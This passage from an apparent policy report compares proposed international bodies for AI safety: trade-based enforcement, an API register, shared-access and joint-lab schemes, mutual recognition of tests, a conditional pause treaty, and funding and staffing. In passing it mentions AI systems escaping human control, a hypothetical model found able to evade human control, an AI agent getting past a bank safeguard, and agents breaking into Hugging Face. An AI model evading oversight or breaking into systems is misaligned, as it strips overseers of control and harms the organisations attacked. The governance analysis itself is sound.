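Trade law is a smaller obstacle. WTO rules let countries restrict trade to protect life or national security, and Trager and colleagues think that restrictions based on an agreed standard would probably pass the WTO's necessity test if they reduced the risk. The test also depends on whether a milder measure would be enough, so a ban on uncertified models would be easier to defend than a ban on every product made using one.

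#### Leaving the penalties until later

Leading AI scientists from China and the West proposed a more gradual route after a meeting in Venice in 2024. Their statement, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, calls for an international body that brings national AI safety authorities together. States would first agree on a few measures, such as registering advanced models and setting "tripwires", warning signs that would prompt stricter controls. Later, they might require compliance for access to their markets.

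Developers would answer to the authorities in their own country, so China could join without admitting foreign inspectors. Starting without penalties also makes the body easier to found. But it leaves the hardest decision, whether to introduce penalties, to governments that may have joined expecting never to make it.

### Controlling the connection to a model

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) suggests a narrower form of control than a trade ban. Her Global AI Treaty Organisation (GAITO) would include governments, large AI companies, research institutions and civil society groups. It would deal only with catastrophes that every government has reason to fear, such as an AI system escaping human control. Its treaty would not mention human rights or other values the members disagree on.

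The GAITO would control application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software sends requests to a model. Providers would have to enter APIs for the most capable models in a central register and sign a contract that sets basic standards. Member states would enforce the contract, and providers that broke it could lose their access keys. Bayer wants the European Union (EU) to start the organisation because the EU has a large market and experience of regulation.

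Her main precedent is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit that coordinates the internet's address system. A website that drops out of that system becomes very hard to reach, so its owner has a strong reason to follow ICANN's rules. AI models don't need such a system. A provider could connect its customers to an unregistered model, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open model without a provider.

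Bayer accepts that nothing physical limits the number of APIs, but argues that a register would still make attacks harder because people usually reach publicly available models through public APIs. That is plausible for closed models, but the register would bind only providers in countries that passed the necessary laws. The GAITO would therefore have the same difficulty as the IAIO if the United States stayed out.

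Bayer also expects governments to compromise more easily over a danger that seems unlikely and distant. But such a danger gives them less reason to pay for tests. A year after she made this argument, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which may have made governments more willing to pay and less willing to give up control.

### Sharing technology

Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative that would give its members access to advanced AI. It would buy access from developers, or pay them to adapt systems to neglected languages and needs. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poorer countries. Governments could get the technology on condition that they accept safety rules.

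This design needs a sponsor, or several rich members willing to act as one, to supply the money or the models up front. If 30 countries each received access worth $20 million a year, the total would be $600 million a year, or roughly ten times ISO's income.

Benefit sharing may appeal to leading countries as a way to increase their share of the world market, as Claire Dennis and colleagues suggested in a 2025 paper cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). However, this commercial motive works against using access as a reward for following safety rules, because a company looking for customers would rather sell to everyone, including countries that ignore the rules.

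How the Collaborative shares its models would affect how long members stay. If it gave members a copy of a model, a government could leave and keep the copy. The Collaborative could instead run the model on its own computers and cut off access for members that stopped complying. That access would lose value, though, whenever a free open model matched the Collaborative's.

Sharing AI can also spread risks, because a model that helps engineers repair a network can help criminals break into it. Ho and colleagues say it may be necessary to exclude states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Even then, the models that interest members most would usually be the riskiest to share.

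Ho and colleagues also doubt that access alone would do much for poorer countries. Many would need trained staff, better infrastructure and local businesses that could put the models to use. The threat of losing access to a model gives a country no reason to comply if it cannot use the model.

#### Joint laboratories

A joint laboratory could share research with less risk. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would follow CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, by pooling researchers and computing power. It would publish its safety findings for everyone and could license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members.

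That arrangement protects the public, but outsiders would get for free the findings that a government worried about accidents most wants. Members would have to value the licences, or the chance to choose research topics, enough to pay their share. The example of CERN suggests that governments will sometimes pay for published research, although publishing particle physics research doesn't threaten companies' trade secrets.

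The Project would also depend on developers to let researchers use their models. Researchers can design some safety tests through an ordinary API. They need access to a model's inner workings to study how it reaches its answers, but Ho and colleagues note that an older, less sensitive model may be enough. Ho and colleagues also worry that the Project could draw safety experts away from the companies that build frontier models, and suggest joint appointments to limit this.

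Other designs would give an international laboratory a monopoly on training models above a certain amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues describe two such plans. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, and Tolga Bilge set it at 10²³. Membership would then be very valuable because it would offer the only legal route to the most capable AI.

But the United States and China would first have to take this work away from their own companies. Both limits are below the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, so they would cover many models that companies already sell. This makes the plans much harder to start now than before most of those models existed.

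### Information, training and a say in the rules

Information costs less to share than computing power, so it suits a body without a sponsor. Withholding it from outsiders gives them a reason to join but can also leave people in danger.

| **Benefit** | **Can the body withhold it?** | **What withholding it would do to safety** |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warnings and fixes | Yes, but they may leak | Serious harm, because outsiders stay exposed |
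| Detailed incident reports | Yes | Some harm, but confidentiality may encourage honest reports |
| Full test results | Yes | Little harm if the body publishes the main findings |
| Testing methods | Only while few people use them | Serious harm, because outsiders test less well |
| Training for evaluators | Yes | Serious harm if outsiders host or use powerful models |
| Recognition of members' tests | Yes | Little harm |
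| A vote on the rules | Yes | Little harm at first, but outsiders may reject the rules |

Suppose a bank in a member country finds that an AI agent can get past a common safeguard. If the body tells only its members, criminals can use the same method against banks elsewhere, and the losses may spread back to members through the payment system. The body should publish the warning and the fix, but it could reserve the full account of the incident for members that report their own. Singapore's proposed pilot would have to make the same distinction.

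Full test results are easier to withhold because they may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, handles secret intelligence from governments. Only a few staff see it, they sign confidentiality agreements, and the agency punishes leaks. Trager and colleagues still expect governments to keep some discoveries to themselves. A government could recommend a safety test without explaining why it was needed, but this might not persuade the other members.

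#### Recognising one another's tests

Scholefield and colleagues point out that national institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country. Members would therefore need to accept one another's results. Suppose ten countries each require a test that costs $5 million. A developer that sells in all ten would pay $50 million if each country insisted on its own test, but $5 million if they all accepted the first result.

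Mutual recognition of test results is one of the more promising benefits for a body without a sponsor. Members save by not repeating one another's tests, and nobody has to fund that saving. The body can also withdraw recognition from a member whose testing becomes careless. The International Electrotechnical Commission already runs a scheme like this for electrical equipment, in which testing organisations review one another and countries agree not to repeat the tests.

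Recognition is a modest material incentive, so it doesn't fully meet the conditions of the "neither" cell. It also saves nothing until several members require tests, so it would help more to sustain a body than to found one.

#### Training and votes

Training can attract countries with few experts. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. An AI body could offer similar help at a modest cost. But refusing to train non-members would be a poor way to pressure them, because a country with weak supervision can endanger its neighbours.

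The body could safely reserve voting for members, although each country's share of the votes would shrink from a fifth in a body of five to a fiftieth in a body of 50. A vote is also worth little until companies or regulators use the standards.

### A small start or a broad one

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates its three proposed memberships on how quickly each could write and revise standards, how widely people would accept those standards, and how much technical knowledge each would have.

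| **Members** | **Speed** | **Acceptance** | **Expertise** | **Example of a suitable standard** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

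These ratings are a researcher's judgements from 2024, not measurements. The first row looks less favourable now because the United States has lost much of its enthusiasm for safety rules. Without the United States, the Seoul group would still have expert institutes but would host few frontier developers. Most of those institutes would also need new powers and more staff before they could write standards.

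The paper identifies American suspicion of China's role in international standards as the main obstacle to the second membership. It suggests that the American institute could work with a single Chinese counterpart, so that China would not be outnumbered by American allies. This work could eventually take place within the dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026.

SC 42 would be the easiest to use because it already exists. Safety institutes could advise their national standards organisations, which often lack deep knowledge of AI. But ISO normally revises a standard every five years, which is far too slow for tests of frontier models.

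The paper suggests that a small group could write a standard and later submit it to SC 42. Researchers disagree about whether outsiders would then accept it. Trager and colleagues think a small agreement could pressure other countries to join a larger one. Ho and colleagues warn that an early club may make it harder to bring in other countries later.

Both could be right, depending on what the founders write. China might accept a method for measuring how well a model hacks computers, even if China had no part in drafting it. It would be less likely to accept a rule that gave the founders permanent control over what counted as too dangerous.

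Voting rules could make a small start less threatening. The IAEA reserves seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, whichever they are at the time. A similar rule for AI would give the United States and China extra influence without naming them, and other countries could earn it later. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic groups. An AI body could use a similar division to stop companies from outvoting everyone else.

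### A treaty that waits for danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which government safety institutes would set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. The institutes would examine any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors would check the developer's security and management. The treaty's most burdensome duty, making sure that work on a model stops, would fall on the developer's government only if the institutes found an unacceptable risk.

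Governments would also need a way to find developers that tried to avoid the tests. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and officials could compare those reports with records of chip sales and data centres' electricity use. Inspectors could visit a site if the figures did not match.

This design makes it easier for governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is to sign the same text. A government that expects AI to remain safe also expects never to have to order a pause, though it would still have to pay for tests from the start.

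The duty to pause would take effect when a company had the most to lose by stopping. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its Chinese rival when the institutes find that its new model can evade human control. The rival can keep working until its own model fails the tests. If the American company needs eight months to fix the problem, it may lose its lead because it was the first to discover the danger.

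A stronger rule would stop every member's developers from going beyond the level at which the first model failed. This would give a government less reason to hide a bad result, but inspectors would need a reliable way to compare unfinished models across countries.

Members could also disagree about whether a model was dangerous enough to stop. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Conversely, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that a model that does well on biology questions may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues put much of the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. Governments that host those developers may prefer to make the institutes prove the danger.

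Setting the threshold would be difficult too. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Members would have to revise the number as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation. Letting the institutes revise it avoids amending the treaty each time, but the institutes would then decide which companies have to pay for tests.

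Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. Their list of provisions has no minimum-participation clause, but one would suit this design. The duty to pause could take effect only after countries with 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power have ratified the treaty. Neither great power would then have to worry about stopping alone, although either could prevent the duty from taking effect.

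### Rules, money and staff

Some designs require little of members at first and add duties later. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general commitments and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Climate negotiators used this method in the 1990s. Scholefield and colleagues report that Maas and Villalobos would list the planned protocols at the start and set dates for negotiating them. Those dates would let members measure progress but would not guarantee agreement.

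A permanent staff is affordable even without a rich sponsor. In Debre and Dijkstra's study, organisations with more than 50 staff were much more likely to survive. A secretariat of 60 people, at $250,000 each, would cost $15 million a year. Twenty members could cover this with average dues of $750,000, and larger economies could pay more under a formula.

An endowment would protect the staff from members that refuse to pay. At a return of 4 per cent, it would take $375 million to produce the same $15 million a year. A foundation or a group of companies could give the money once and would then have no further payments to withhold. But without dues, the body could not tell from missed payments that members had stopped caring. It might therefore combine a smaller endowment with modest dues.

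Neither source would pay for much frontier research or testing. The scientists who met in Venice wanted independent safety funds to grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. If that spending were only $30 billion a year worldwide, the funds would need $10 billion a year, well over 100 times ISO's income. A body with $15 million would have to rely on national institutes for the expensive tests.

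The staff also need some independence from the governments they assess. Trager and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Ranjit Lall to support a permanent secretariat independent of the members. But they also suggest that the governing body could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Staff who need governments' votes to keep their jobs may be reluctant to criticise those governments. Long terms without re-election would reduce this problem.

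Peer review like that of the Financial Action Task Force would keep the permanent staff small. Trager and colleagues want their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) to copy the task force's checks on whether regulation works in practice. Reviewers may go easy on a country that will soon review theirs. Publishing the reports would make such leniency more embarrassing, although the body would have to leave out sensitive details about models.

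Rotating hosts would prevent one government from controlling every meeting. Britain's assumption of the institute network's leadership shows that a group can change leaders without closing. Moving a secretariat is harder, because engineers need secure computers and may not want to move their families every two years. It would be simpler to rotate the chair and the meetings and leave the staff in one place.

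### The case against a new body

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no single organisation can govern AI. It predicts a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with no central authority. Climate policy already works like this, through treaties, a scientific panel, development banks and networks of cities.

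The paper gives three reasons why this would suit AI. Governments have to make progress on several problems at once, such as access for poorer countries and military uses. They can choose different members for each problem. They can act through informal agreements, without spending years on a treaty.

This paper's forecast has held up well. Governments have since created several overlapping groups, and their safety agreements have mostly been voluntary. The paper was less accurate in suggesting that interest in a single institution had faded. Norway and Finland revived the idea in 2026, making the same comparison to the IAEA that OpenAI's founders made in 2023.

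Huw Roberts and colleagues also favour strengthening existing institutions, according to Scholefield and colleagues. They suggest that an expert body could informally identify common goals and help the institutions exchange information. This would cost far less than a new treaty organisation and put less strain on small foreign ministries.

But governments that use an existing body have to accept its members and practices. The OECD does not include China. The ITU does, but critics say its weak procedures have let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and several important participants, including some large American companies, have dropped out. Americans are heavily overrepresented in IEEE. ISO includes both China and the United States, but it works slowly and charges for most of its standards.

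The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges two general drawbacks of a regime complex. With nobody in charge of the whole group, institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone. Governments can also take a proposal to whichever institution is most likely to support it, or create a rival institution. The paper cites cyberspace governance as a warning, because disagreements among major powers have left it badly fragmented.

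Whether a new body would help depends on what is missing. If governments are unwilling to make their developers take safety tests, a new charter will not change their minds. If they need a secure place to compare incident reports, they could give the institute network a small permanent office. A new treaty organisation makes most sense if governments want to give it powers that no existing body has, such as the right to inspect data centres or order a pause. The agreements governments reached in 2026 gave nobody those powers.

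### The designs compared

| **Design** | **What members gain** | **Need for a sponsor** | **Main risk** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IAIO** (Trager and colleagues) | Trade with other members and help with monitoring | High, because large markets have to impose the restrictions | The United States stays out, or a key market leaves |
| **Body of safety authorities** (Gardels) | Contact with other regulators and common safety measures | Low at first, but high once trade penalties begin | Members never add the penalties |
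| **GAITO** (Bayer) | Registered access to models and a say in the rules | High, with the EU expected to lead | Open models and unregistered providers escape control |
| **Frontier AI Collaborative** (Ho and colleagues) | Access to advanced AI | High, because someone has to supply the money or models | Dangerous capabilities spread |
| **AI Safety Project** (Ho and colleagues) | Influence over research and cheap licences | Moderate, because several members could share the cost | Outsiders get the safety findings free |
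| **Club for sharing tests and incidents** | Detailed reports, training and recognition of tests | Low | Members hide their worst incidents |
| **Conditional treaty** (Scholefield and colleagues) | Assurance that rivals will also stop dangerous work | Two leading states, the United States and China, have to join | Members dispute the danger or hide it |
| **Stronger existing bodies** (Carnegie Endowment) | A choice of forums and lower starting costs | Low | Nobody takes responsibility for frontier testing |
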